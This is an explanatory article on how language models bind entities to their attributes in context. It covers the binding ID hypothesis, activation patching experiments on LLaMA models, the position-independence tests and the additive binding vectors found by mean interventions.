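# Binding ID vectors: how language models tie entities to their attributes

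## What is the binding problem, and how can it be studied inside a language model?

A language model is given a text saying that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and is then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok" from the text, the model has to link Bob with Thailand internally. A record of which people and countries the text mentions isn't enough, because the same four names would fit a text in which Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France. Alice and Bob are the *entities*, France and Thailand are their *attributes*, and an entity together with its attribute forms a *pair*. *Binding* means representing which attribute belongs to which entity in a given text, and the binding problem is the question of how a system made of numbers can do this.

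The problem arises whenever a text describes two or more things of the same kind, which happens on almost every page. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used the example of Alice and Bob and proposed that models solve the problem with a *binding ID*, an abstract label that an entity shares with its attribute. Testing that proposal requires experiments on a model's internals, but a little arithmetic is enough to show why a model needs something like a binding ID.

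### Why a list of features is not enough

Neural networks represent things as vectors, that is, as lists of numbers. Suppose a network has one vector for "red", one for "blue", one for "square" and one for "circle", and represents a scene by adding up the vectors of everything in it. A red square next to a blue circle and a blue square next to a red circle then come out the same:

$$(\text{red} + \text{square}) + (\text{blue} + \text{circle}) = (\text{blue} + \text{square}) + (\text{red} + \text{circle})$$

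The order of addition makes no difference, so the brackets on either side have no effect. Longer vectors would not help, and neither would a more capable network at a later stage, because it would receive identical input for two different scenes. This is usually called the "superposition catastrophe", which *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces to work by Christoph von der Malsburg in 1986. The problem does not appear when only one object is in view, and *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) points out that most pattern-recognition benchmarks of the time had only one prominent object.

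Psychologists had met the same problem in human vision. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) showed six people cards with up to 30 coloured letters. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, search time rose by about 60 milliseconds per letter, as if people checked the letters one by one. When the target was any blue letter or any S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained a target. Treisman and Gelade proposed that the visual system registers colours and shapes separately and in parallel, and that focused attention is the "glue" that joins them into objects. Without it, a person may see a colour on the wrong shape. (Attention here means concentrating on a place, which is different from the operation called attention in language models.) It remained unclear how the brain joins features. The candidates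 listed in *The Binding Problem* (Treisman, 1996) were cells tuned to particular combinations of features, spatial attention, and synchronised firing across brain areas.

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* used this difficulty to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Their example was the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. A list of features can't distinguish this from the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, even if the features include roles, such as John as the one who acts and Mary as the one acted upon. The list still doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. A separate feature for every combination would fix this, but it would require many more features. Representing a thousand names and two hundred countries takes 1,200 features if each has its own, and 200,000 if each combination does, and that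 covers only the relation of living somewhere. Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that the number for a whole language would be on the order of its number of sentences.

They concluded that thought needs symbols with parts, and that a network might implement these symbols but could not replace them. The dispute has since become experimental. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, report symbol-like mechanisms, including binding IDs, in networks they trained from scratch.

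Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave an early mathematical reply in defence of neural networks. His method still adds vectors, but first multiplies the two vectors in each pair, a *role* and a *filler*. In the coloured shapes example, the shape can be the role and the colour the filler. A filler vector $f$ is bound to a role vector $r$ by taking their tensor product $f \otimes r$, a table whose entries are all the products $f_i r_j$. The sum of these tables represents the scene.

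Two-number vectors are enough to see it work. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and likewise square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). With colours as rows and shapes as columns,

$$\text{red}\otimes\text{square} + \text{blue}\otimes\text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{blue}\otimes\text{square} + \text{red}\otimes\text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The tables for the two scenes now differ, and the colours are easy to recover from them. Multiplying the first table by the vector for "square" gives (1, 0), which is red, and multiplying the second gives (0, 1), which is blue. In general, if the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, multiplying the whole sum by the role $r_k$ leaves only the filler $f_k$.

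So a network can bind in principle, but the table is large, since a filler of $n$ numbers and a role of $m$ numbers produce $nm$ entries. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers each, a common width in language models of a few billion parameters, give a table of nearly 17 million numbers.

### What a transformer has to work with

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, represents a scene with many vectors rather than one. It cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token gets its own vector, which a stack of layers then refines. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*, and a token's activations from the first layer to the last make up its *residual stream*.

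Layers work on the residual stream by adding to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with some technical scaling left out, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. What one layer writes therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, treats every token on its own. Only the *attention* step moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a query, and for each token that may be read, a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the model adds to the token that is doing the reading.

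The activation at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In the example, the activation at "France" can therefore contain information about Alice, but the activation at "Alice" cannot contain information about France. The question comes last, so the activations at its tokens can contain information about all four names.

Because "Alice", "France", "Bob" and "Thailand" each keep a vector of their own, adding a small tag to each vector could be enough to solve the binding problem. "Alice" and "France" would get one tag, and "Bob" and "Thailand" another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with Bob's tag. Addition can work here because the four vectors stay separate. If the model summed them into one, the catastrophe would return, since the tags would add up to the same total however they were distributed. The vectors also stay the same length,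 unlike Smolensky's tables, and the number of tags depends on how many pairs the text contains, so the model doesn't need Fodor and Pylyshyn's feature for every possible combination.

A tag would work, but models may not use one. The architecture would equally allow a model to copy Alice's name into the activation at "France", or to use the words' positions in the text.

### Facts from the text and facts from training

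To get from Bob to Bangkok, the model has to combine two kinds of fact. It learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and it stores that fact in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that are the same for every text. The other fact, that Bob lives in Thailand, holds only in this text. The weights do not change while the model reads, so Feng and Steinhardt argue that the binding between Bob and Thailand has to be in the activations.

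The word "binding" also appears in research on facts stored in a model's weights. A model with the reversal curse learns "A is B" in training but cannot supply "B is A". *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) argues that it is, and attributes the failure to inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts. This failure concerns how training stores knowledge, so a model could have a severe form of it and still easily match Alice and Bob to their countries when the prompt states them.

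### Probing and patching

The simplest way to study binding is to ask the model questions. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, gave Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models a description of an initial state and a series of changes, then asked for the final state of an entity. Only the GPT-3.5 models could do the task. Tests like this show whether a model gets the bindings right, but not how, since a model that uses tags and a model that copies names may give the same answers.

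A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the model's activations. If it succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information in some form, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021) remarks in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed that the model does use it. Barez and colleagues give several ways this assumption can fail. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property, or later layers may never use the information. A sufficiently powerful probe may even extract the property from noise, so careful studies also train the same probe on random labels and compare the results.

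Probes can easily mislead researchers, especially about binding. A probe could read the activation at a country and predict whether the country belongs to the first person mentioned or the second. In texts like the example, the first country always belongs to the first person, so a probe that detects only a word's position in the text would score perfectly, whether or not the model uses that position to answer questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, which other experiments must then confirm.

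The main experiment for that purpose is *patching*, also known as an interchange intervention, in which researchers replace an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run and see how this affects the answer. For example, the original can be the text about Alice and Bob, and the source can be a second text of the same form, in which Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dave in the capital of Egypt. Feng and Steinhardt's procedure then goes as follows.

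1. Run the model on the original text and save the activations of every token at every layer.
2. Run it on the source text and save those activations too.
3. In the saved activations of the original, replace those at "France" with those at "Italy" from the source. Leave all the others as they were, including those of later tokens, so that the change cannot spread through the rest of the text.
4. Ask the model where Alice lives and where Bob lives, and let it answer from the altered activations.

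If the answer for Alice is still Paris, the activations at "France" had no effect on it. If it changes to Rome while Bob's stays Bangkok, those activations did affect the answer, and the model now treats Italy as Alice's country. Both results are evidence about what the model uses, because the researchers changed only the swapped activations. Researchers can also swap part of an activation. Barez and colleagues describe patches confined to a *subspace*, a small set of directions in activation space that carries one kind of information.

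The information a patch can locate depends on how the two texts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the activations that deal with the landmark, while patching from a prompt in Italian locates those that deal with the language. The swap of France for Italy has the same limitation. Both countries come first in their texts and belong to the first person, so if each carries a tag for "first pair", the swap replaces that tag with an identical one. An answer of "Rome" would then show where the model keeps the country, but would be consistent with both a model that uses a tag and one that goes purely by position. To distinguish the two, an experiment has to change the tag or the position while keeping the country the same.

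Binding is harder to study because it is a relation between two places in the text. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that test whether an activation is *sufficient* to restore a behaviour from patches that test whether it is *necessary* to maintain it, and the two tests can disagree. When an output depends on two components together, breaking either one ruins it, but restoring one while the other remains broken does not bring it back. A match between a tag on Bob and a tag on Thailand would depend on both tags in this way. A convincing experiment therefore has to alter the entity alone, the attribute alone, and both at once. It also has to cover more than one sort of text, since patching supports conclusions only about prompts like those tested, and the mechanism that handles two people and two countries may not be the one that handles twenty.

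## What is a binding ID, and what is the evidence that models use one?

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a language model attaches binding IDs to entities and attributes as it reads and later answers questions by matching these labels. The labels do not depend on the words, so Alice and France get the same label in one text as Carol and Italy get in another, provided each pair comes first in its text. The hypothesis has four steps:

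1. The model forms an abstract label for the k-th pair. Counting starts at 0, so Alice and France get label 0, and Bob and Thailand get label 1.
2. It stores the entity and the label together in the activations at the entity.
3. It stores the attribute and the label together in the activations at the attribute.
4. When a question names an entity, the model looks for the attribute with the same label and answers from that.

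The hypothesis also implies that only the country and the label in the activations at "France" should affect the answers, even though those activations may contain other information about the text.

Two *binding functions* put this into symbols. $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ stands for activations that represent entity $e$ with label $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ for activations that represent attribute $a$ with label $k$. For the example, the model would hold

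$$\Gamma_E(\text{Alice},0),\quad \Gamma_A(\text{France},0),\quad \Gamma_E(\text{Bob},1),\quad \Gamma_A(\text{Thailand},1).$$

Replacing $\Gamma_A(\text{France},0)$ with $\Gamma_A(\text{Italy},0)$ should bind Alice to Italy. Swapping the two countries' labels, which gives $\Gamma_A(\text{France},1)$ and $\Gamma_A(\text{Thailand},0)$, should bind Alice to Thailand and Bob to France, even though every word stays where it was. In general, if a permutation $\pi$ gives attribute $a_j$ the label $\pi(j)$, then entity $e_k$ should be bound to $a_{\pi^{-1}(k)}$, the attribute whose label is $k$. The functions don't specify how a word and a label combine inside the activations.

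If models use binding IDs, two testable predictions follow. *Factorizability* means that replacing the activations of one entity or attribute changes only that entity or attribute. *Position independence* means that moving activations to other positions doesn't change the model's answers, because each activation still contains its binding ID.

### The CAPITALS task and its scoring

Feng and Steinhardt ran most of their experiments on a task they call CAPITALS. The prompt starts with an instruction to answer briefly from the context. The sentences about Alice and Bob come next, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in and an unfinished answer, "Bob lives in the city of". The next token should be "Bangkok".

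All names, countries and capitals in the task are single tokens, which makes patching simpler. In another task from the same paper, the attributes were short biographies. Patching the entity worked, but patching the first token of the biography did not replace the attribute, because the information was spread over many tokens.

The researchers used LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. For each measurement, they sampled 100 texts, asked about every person in each, and recorded the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each capital. The *mean log probability* is the average of this number for the correct capital. Accuracy is how often the correct capital has a higher probability than the others, which would be 50% by chance when the text has two pairs.

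Accuracy alone can be misleading here, because a model may favour one answer whatever the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 strongly favoured answers that appeared near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. They estimated such biases by asking the model to judge an empty input such as "N/A", then rescaled its probabilities so that each answer was equally likely for that input.

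Feng and Steinhardt credit them for their own main measure, *median-calibrated accuracy*, but estimate the preference differently. They take the median log probability of the first attribute's capital over all texts and all questions, do the same for the second attribute, and subtract:

$$\tilde\Phi_{E_k}(A_l) = \Phi_{E_k}(A_l) - m(A_l).$$

Here $\Phi_{E_k}(A_l)$ is the log probability of the answer that fits attribute $l$ when the question names entity $k$, and $m(A_l)$ is the median. The model's calibrated answer is the one with the highest $\tilde\Phi$. Invented numbers for a single text show the effect, with medians of −2.25 for Paris and −0.8 for Bangkok:

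| Question about | Paris | Bangkok | Paris, calibrated | Bangkok, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1.5 | −1.2 | +0.75 | −0.4 |
| Bob | −3.0 | −0.4 | −0.75 | +0.4 |

Before calibration, Bangkok wins both times and the accuracy is 50%; after calibration, both answers are right. Calibration wouldn't help a model whose probabilities for Paris and Bangkok didn't depend on which person the question named. Subtracting the medians would still leave one answer winning both times, so the accuracy would stay at chance. But calibration can credit a model with a correct answer it would not have given, as in the first row. Calibrated accuracy is therefore a good measure of whether the model's output depends on the binding, but a poor measure of how often a user would get the right city.

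### Exchanging one entity or attribute

To test factorizability, Feng and Steinhardt used the patching procedure with two texts of two pairs each. Take Alice in France and Bob in Thailand as the original, and Carol in Italy and Dave in Egypt as the source. The researchers patched the entity of one pair, its attribute, both, or neither, and then asked about all four people. For patches to the first pair, the hypothesis predicts these answers:

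| Patch | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Bangkok | no preference |
| Italy for France | Rome | Bangkok | no preference |
| Carol for Alice | no preference | Bangkok | Paris |
| Both | no preference | Bangkok | Rome |

The measured log probabilities matched the predictions for patches to either pair. With Italy patched in, the model gave Rome a high probability when asked about Alice and still answered Bangkok for Bob. With both patches, it answered Rome for Carol, and when asked about Alice it gave all four capitals roughly equal probabilities.

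This counts against the idea that the model copies Alice's name into the activations at "France". If it did, the activations at "Italy" would have contained Carol's name, and the model would have found no match for Alice. Since the model instead placed Alice in Rome, the activations at a country apparently contain no information about which person lives there, or at least none that the model uses. Not every model passes this test on every task. On a multiple-choice task, Feng and Steinhardt found that the activations did not factorize in this way, and concluded that the model bound the options directly to their letters.

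The researchers froze all other activations of the text, so only the patched ones could have caused a new answer. Freezing also made the test stricter in one respect, because the full stop after "France" kept activations that the model had computed from France. The answer changed to Rome anyway. But because of the freezing, the experiment shows only how finished activations store a pair, not how the model creates the label.

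Feng and Steinhardt also found information about an entity's binding at two tokens, the name and the token after it, which is "lives" in CAPITALS. They patched both together in all their experiments, because patching the name alone would have left some of Alice's binding information in place. This does little to weaken the hypothesis, but "the activations at the entity" in step 2 has to mean the activations at both tokens.

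### Moving activations to another position

France and Italy both come first in their texts, so factorizability alone cannot show whether the model uses a label or a position. Feng and Steinhardt therefore needed to change an activation's position without changing its contents.

The design of their models made this possible. Some transformers, GPT-2 among them, add a vector for the token position to each token at the start, where it mixes with everything else in the residual stream. The LLaMA and Pythia models use *rotary position embeddings* instead, a method that Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. These leave the residual stream alone and act inside each attention step. They split every query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token position, with a different speed for each pair. When a token at position $m$ reads one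 at position $n$, the match between query and key is

$$(R_m W_q x_m)^\top (R_n W_k x_n) = x_m^\top W_q^\top R_{n-m} W_k x_n,$$

where $x_m$ and $x_n$ are the two activations, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the weights that turn them into a query and a key, and $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$. Only the distance $n-m$ remains on the right-hand side. If a pair of numbers turns by 0.1 radians per token, for example, a question at position 60 and a country at position 20 differ by 4 radians.

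Replacing $R_n$ with $R_{n^*}$ while leaving $x_n$ unchanged makes an activation appear at position $n^*$. Two activations can even appear at the same position, which is impossible in a real text.

In the CAPITALS sentences, "Alice" and "Bob" are about nine tokens apart, say at positions 20 and 29. Feng and Steinhardt moved Alice's activations to 21 and Bob's to 28, then to 22 and 27, and so on until the two had traded places. They did the same with the two countries in a separate run. If the model found the answer by token position, the full exchange should have reversed its answers, so that it answered Bangkok for Alice, whereas if it used labels, its answers should not have changed.

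For the entities, the mean log probabilities were nearly the same at the end as at the start. For the attributes, they drifted slightly and gradually, with a country's capital becoming more probable the later the country appeared to be. This drift was far from a reversal, and its direction was the same whichever person the question named.

The result concerns token position at the time of answering. The model computed Alice's activations when she was the first person in the text, so they may contain a record of her being first, which would move with them. The label could therefore still be a record of the order of mention.

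### Is the drift only a bias?

Feng and Steinhardt call the drift a position-dependent bias to correct for when looking for binding. They give one reason based on its cause and another based on its effect.

The proposed cause is that rotary embeddings weaken attention over long distances. A country that appears further from the question would get less attention, and its capital would lose some probability. Su and colleagues do describe such a decay, but what they derive is an upper limit on the match between a query and a key:

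$$|\text{match}| \le \Big(\max_i |h_{i+1}-h_i|\Big)\sum_i |S_{i+1}|,$$

where $h_i$ comes from the $i$-th pair of numbers in the query and key, and $S_i$ depends only on the distance. The sum tends to shrink as the distance grows. The match itself can still rise, as long as it stays below the limit.

The match between a query and a key often need not fall with distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key gets the most attention at that distance, and that random queries and keys have an expected match of zero at every distance. The match did decay when all the entries of the query and key were equal, but trained models don't produce queries and keys like that. In Google's Gemma 7B, most of the weight was on the slowest rotations. The slowest turn by about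 one ten-thousandth of a radian per token, or about a thousandth of a radian over the nine tokens between the two countries in CAPITALS, which is too little to matter. If LLaMA-30b is similar, any decay over that distance would have to come from the faster rotations, which it may use less.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that decay within each layer competes with a bias towards the start of the text. This bias grows over the layers because early tokens also have an indirect influence through all the later tokens that attend to them. It probably matters less in the swapping experiment, where the activations of the text are already fixed and only the tokens of the question still attend to them. But a preference for late answers doesn't require rotary embeddings, since the GPT-3 models that Zhao and colleagues tested had one and add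 learned position vectors instead, as GPT-2 does. Rotary decay is therefore a possible cause of the drift, but nobody has shown that it is the actual one. Feng and Steinhardt offer it only as plausible, and leave it to future work to predict the size of the drift from the rotary parameters.

Their argument about the drift's effect is much stronger, and it holds whatever causes the drift. The drift makes the capital of a country mentioned late more probable, whether the question is about Alice or Bob. It therefore carries no information about who lives where, so median calibration can subtract it without using the right answers. The researchers also describe a second correction, which gives all the attributes the same apparent position so that the model can't use differences in token position to choose between them.

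So "bias" seems the right word if the question is where the binding is, but the bias can still cause errors. When two capitals have similar probabilities, a small shift towards the later one can determine which city the model names, and a calibrated score will not show the error.

### From the two properties to the mechanism

Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that no other mechanism would pass both tests, at least for texts with two pairs. The argument is needed because passing two tests doesn't usually rule out other mechanisms. They define the mechanism by two claims: that binding functions exist, so activations of the form $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ can replace the real ones, and that the model pairs whatever has matching labels, in any arrangement.

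The first claim follows from factorizability. We can construct $\Gamma_E(\text{Carol},0)$ by saving the activations at Carol from any text in which Carol is the first entity, because factorizability guarantees that they will work in any other text of the task.

The other claim can be tested with an arrangement that no ordinary text would produce. The words come in the order Alice, France, Bob, Thailand, but Alice and Thailand have label 1, while Bob and France have label 0. This arrangement can be built in two steps.

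1. Start from any text with two pairs and patch in Bob as the first entity, France as the first attribute, Alice as the second entity and Thailand as the second attribute. By factorizability, the model now answers Paris for Bob and Bangkok for Alice.
2. Exchange the apparent positions of Alice and Bob. By position independence, the answers stay the same.

Alice is now next to France, but the model still answers Bangkok. Neither position nor the words can explain this. Alice and Thailand both came from the second pair of a text, and the binding ID is whatever their activations retain of that. The same two steps produce every other combination of binding IDs and positions.

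The conclusion follows from the argument's assumptions, but it is weaker than the phrase "binding ID mechanism" might suggest. The argument assumes that both properties hold exactly, but in the measurements they hold only approximately, with a drift for attributes. It also assumes that patches and moves still work when combined. It defines the mechanism by how answers change after substitutions, so it does not show what the labels look like or how the model compares them. The labels on Alice and France could even be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a match.

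The restriction to two pairs has turned out to matter most. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that retrieval by order of mention works well for entities near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models also rely on other mechanisms. The CAPITALS experiments could not have revealed this because, with only two pairs, there is no middle.

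Each of these experiments exchanged or moved whole activations rather than changing the label alone, so Feng and Steinhardt had to infer the label from the pattern of answers. They therefore went on to use mean interventions, which change an activation's label but not its word or position.

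## How do we know that binding works by adding vectors?

Exchanging whole activations showed that the activations at "France" contain a country and a label, but not how the two combine. The model could multiply them, as in Smolensky's tables. It could rotate the country's vector by an angle that depends on the label, or learn an unrelated vector for every combination of country and label. Feng and Steinhardt proposed the simplest arrangement, a sum:

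$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k), \qquad \Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k).$$

Here $f_A(a)$ represents the attribute and the *binding vector* $b_A(k)$ represents its label, each independently of the other. Entities have their own versions of both, so a binding ID is a pair of vectors, $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$. Each vector has a part for every layer, because the experiments treat a token's activations at all layers as one object.

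A sum is a reasonable guess because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. But MLPs are nonlinear, so they could easily mix country and label in a way that no sum describes.

### Only differences can be measured

Take the activations at France when it is the second attribute, and subtract those at France when it is the first. If the formula is right, the country cancels:

$$\Delta_A(k) = \Gamma_A(a,k) - \Gamma_A(a,0) = b_A(k) - b_A(0).$$

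The right-hand side does not contain $a$, so this *difference vector* must be the same for every country. The activations of all countries in first place form a cloud of points, and the cloud for second place is the same cloud shifted by $\Delta_A(1)$. The four activations for France and Thailand in first and second place are therefore the corners of a parallelogram.

Real activations also vary with the other words in the text, so one subtraction gives a poor estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples, each time subtracting the activations at the first attribute of one text from those at the k-th attribute of another. The two texts can mention different countries, but both draw them from the same list, so the average of $f_A$ is the same for both and still cancels.

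The binding vectors themselves remain unknown, and more data would not help. For any vector $c$,

$$f_A(a) + b_A(k) = \big(f_A(a) + c\big) + \big(b_A(k) - c\big),$$

so a constant can move from one term to the other without changing a single activation. Whatever the activations of all countries have in common, such as a component for "this is a country", could belong to either term. A convention can settle the matter on paper. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, split activations into a similar sum to study how models infer which task they face, and they require the task vectors to average to zero. With two binding IDs, the same rule would give $b_A(0) = -\tfrac12\Delta_A(1)$ and $b_A(1) = +\tfrac12\Delta_A(1)$. This makes the vectors definite but adds no knowledge about the model.

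The missing constant doesn't matter when changing a label, because going from label $j$ to label $k$ requires adding $b_A(k) - b_A(j) = \Delta_A(k) - \Delta_A(j)$, and $c$ cancels. But researchers cannot delete a label by subtracting $b_A(k)$, because they don't know the constant it contains. They can only give two attributes the same label, so that the model can no longer tell them apart. The differences also don't show how the label on Alice resembles the label on France, because entities and attributes each have their own unknown constant. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) note in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* that the earlier method left this relationship open.

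### An example with four numbers

Suppose an attribute's activation has only four numbers. The first two represent the country and the last two the label. France with label 0 is (2, 0, 1, 0), and Thailand with label 1 is (0, 2, 0, 1). Alice's tag is (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1). To answer a question about a person, the model takes the dot product of that person's tag with the last two numbers of each country, which means multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding the results. It then picks the country with the higher total.

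For Alice, France scores 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and Thailand scores 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so the answer is Paris. For Bob, the scores are reversed.

The difference vector is $\Delta_A(1) = (0, 0, -1, 1)$. Adding it to France and subtracting it from Thailand exchanges their labels, and exchanging the tags of Alice and Bob as well restores the original answers:

| | France | Thailand | Alice's tag | Bob's tag | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
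|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Paris | Bangkok |
| Country labels exchanged | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Bangkok | Paris |
| Both exchanged | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Paris | Bangkok |

The first two numbers never change, so France remains France throughout.

The example also shows the free constant. The obvious way to split the activations is $b_A(0) = (0,0,1,0)$ and $b_A(1) = (0,0,0,1)$, with $f_A(\text{France}) = (2,0,0,0)$ and $f_A(\text{Thailand}) = (0,2,0,0)$. Subtracting $(0,0,1,0)$ from both $b_A$ vectors and adding it to both $f_A$ vectors gives $b_A(0) = (0,0,0,0)$ and $b_A(1) = (0,0,-1,1)$, with $f_A(\text{France}) = (2,0,1,0)$ and $f_A(\text{Thailand}) = (0,2,1,0)$, which produce the same activations.

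In one respect the example is too simple. Its dot product works because Alice's tag and France's label are the same two numbers, whereas in a real model $b_E(0)$ and $b_A(0)$ can be quite different vectors. If Alice's tag were (0, 1) and Bob's (1, 0) from the start, a plain dot product would put Alice in Thailand. The model would need a comparison that has learned which entity tag goes with which attribute label. The simplest kind is *bilinear*, which puts a matrix $H$ between the two vectors:

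$$\text{match}(k,k') = b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k').$$

The matrix $H = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ swaps the two numbers of a tag, so Alice's (0, 1) again matches France's (1, 0). Feng and colleagues assume that real models have such a matrix and that the match is high only when $k = k'$. Attention is a natural place for it, because the query-key match is already bilinear in the two activations. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) has since isolated subspaces for binding in the query-key match.

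### Exchanging the labels in a real model

Feng and Steinhardt did with LLaMA-30b what the table does with four numbers. They estimated $\Delta_A(1)$ and $\Delta_E(1)$ from CAPITALS texts, then changed the activations of two-pair texts:

$$Z_{A_0} \to Z_{A_0} + \Delta_A(1), \qquad Z_{A_1} \to Z_{A_1} - \Delta_A(1),$$

where $Z_{A_0}$ and $Z_{A_1}$ are the activations at the first and second attribute. This is a *mean intervention*. The corresponding change for entities uses $\Delta_E(1)$. Nothing comes from a second text about other people, and the countries keep their places, so if the answers reverse, the added vector must be responsible.

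The researchers scored the answers against the original text, using calibrated accuracy. They also repeated each intervention with random vectors of the same length as the difference vectors:

| Labels exchanged | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Attributes | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
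| Entities | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The accuracies near zero matter most. An intervention that only damaged the activations would leave accuracy at chance, about 0.5, whereas an accuracy of 0.00 means that the model consistently favored the other person's capital.

The double exchange alters all four activations, twice as many as either single exchange, yet the model returns to its original answers. This is what we would expect if the model compares a label at the name with a label at the country. If the attribute vector simply pushed the model towards the wrong capital, it would be hard to explain why a second change, at the names, cancels the first.

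With only two pairs, any wrong answer is also the exchanged answer. Three pairs allow a stricter test because there are two possible wrong answers. Suppose the context places Alice in France, Bob in Thailand and Carol in Italy. Feng and Steinhardt shifted labels in a cycle, from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, by adding $\Delta(1)$ to the first activation, $\Delta(2) - \Delta(1)$ to the second and $-\Delta(2)$ to the third. If the three names shift, Alice gets label 1 and should now match Thailand, while Bob matches Italy and Carol matches France. If the three countries shift instead, France gets label 1 and should match Bob, so the answers should cycle in the opposite direction. The models' answers followed these shifts on most of the tasks Feng and Steinhardt tried.

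Li and Webb later obtained the reversal in small networks, using sequences of two pairs of arbitrary tokens followed by one of the entities. They subtracted the average activation for one binding ID and added the average for the other. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the network's output then becomes exactly the answer expected from the exchange. A high flip rate is harder to achieve than a high calibrated accuracy, because the output can be any of the roughly 20,000 tokens in the network's vocabulary, not just one of two attributes. When the training data was varied enough, the flip rate was 100%.

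The random vectors are a weaker control than they appear in the table. They show that not every disturbance of this size reverses the answers. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. With 5,120 dimensions, the width of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, a random vector typically has only about 1.4% of its length along a given direction. So most random vectors would do little even if many other meaningful directions could reverse the answers.

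The number of random vectors matters too. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used mean differences to steer a model between, for example, the colour of a cup in reality and its colour in a painting. They compared each vector with 20 random vectors of the same length, because single random draws had proved unreliable. A more demanding control for binding would use difference vectors from another real contrast between texts, such as past and present tense, scaled to the same length.

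### Labels that no text produces

Exchanging two labels tests only two points in activation space. The model might treat $b(0)$ and $b(1)$ as fixed codewords and be unable to use a vector halfway between them. Feng and Steinhardt therefore tested labels they constructed themselves, this time in LLaMA-13b to save computation.

They first averaged over texts with three pairs to get $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$ for both entities and attributes. Then they did the following with texts that had two pairs.

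1. They subtracted $\Delta_E(1)$ and $\Delta_A(1)$ from the second pair, so that both pairs had label 0. Accuracy fell to chance.
2. They added $\eta_0\Delta(1) + \nu_0\Delta(2)$ to the first pair, with fixed numbers $\eta_0$ and $\nu_0$. The entity and the attribute received the same combination, each built from its own difference vectors.
3. They added $\eta_1\Delta(1) + \nu_1\Delta(2)$ to the second pair and measured the accuracy while varying $\eta_1$ and $\nu_1$ over a grid.

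Accuracy stayed near 50% when the second pair's label was close to the first pair's, and was consistently high when it was further away. This held for labels between the three original ones and for labels well outside the triangle they form, including combinations with negative coefficients. Feng and Steinhardt concluded that binding vectors occupy a continuous subspace, in which the distance between two labels determines how well the model can distinguish them.

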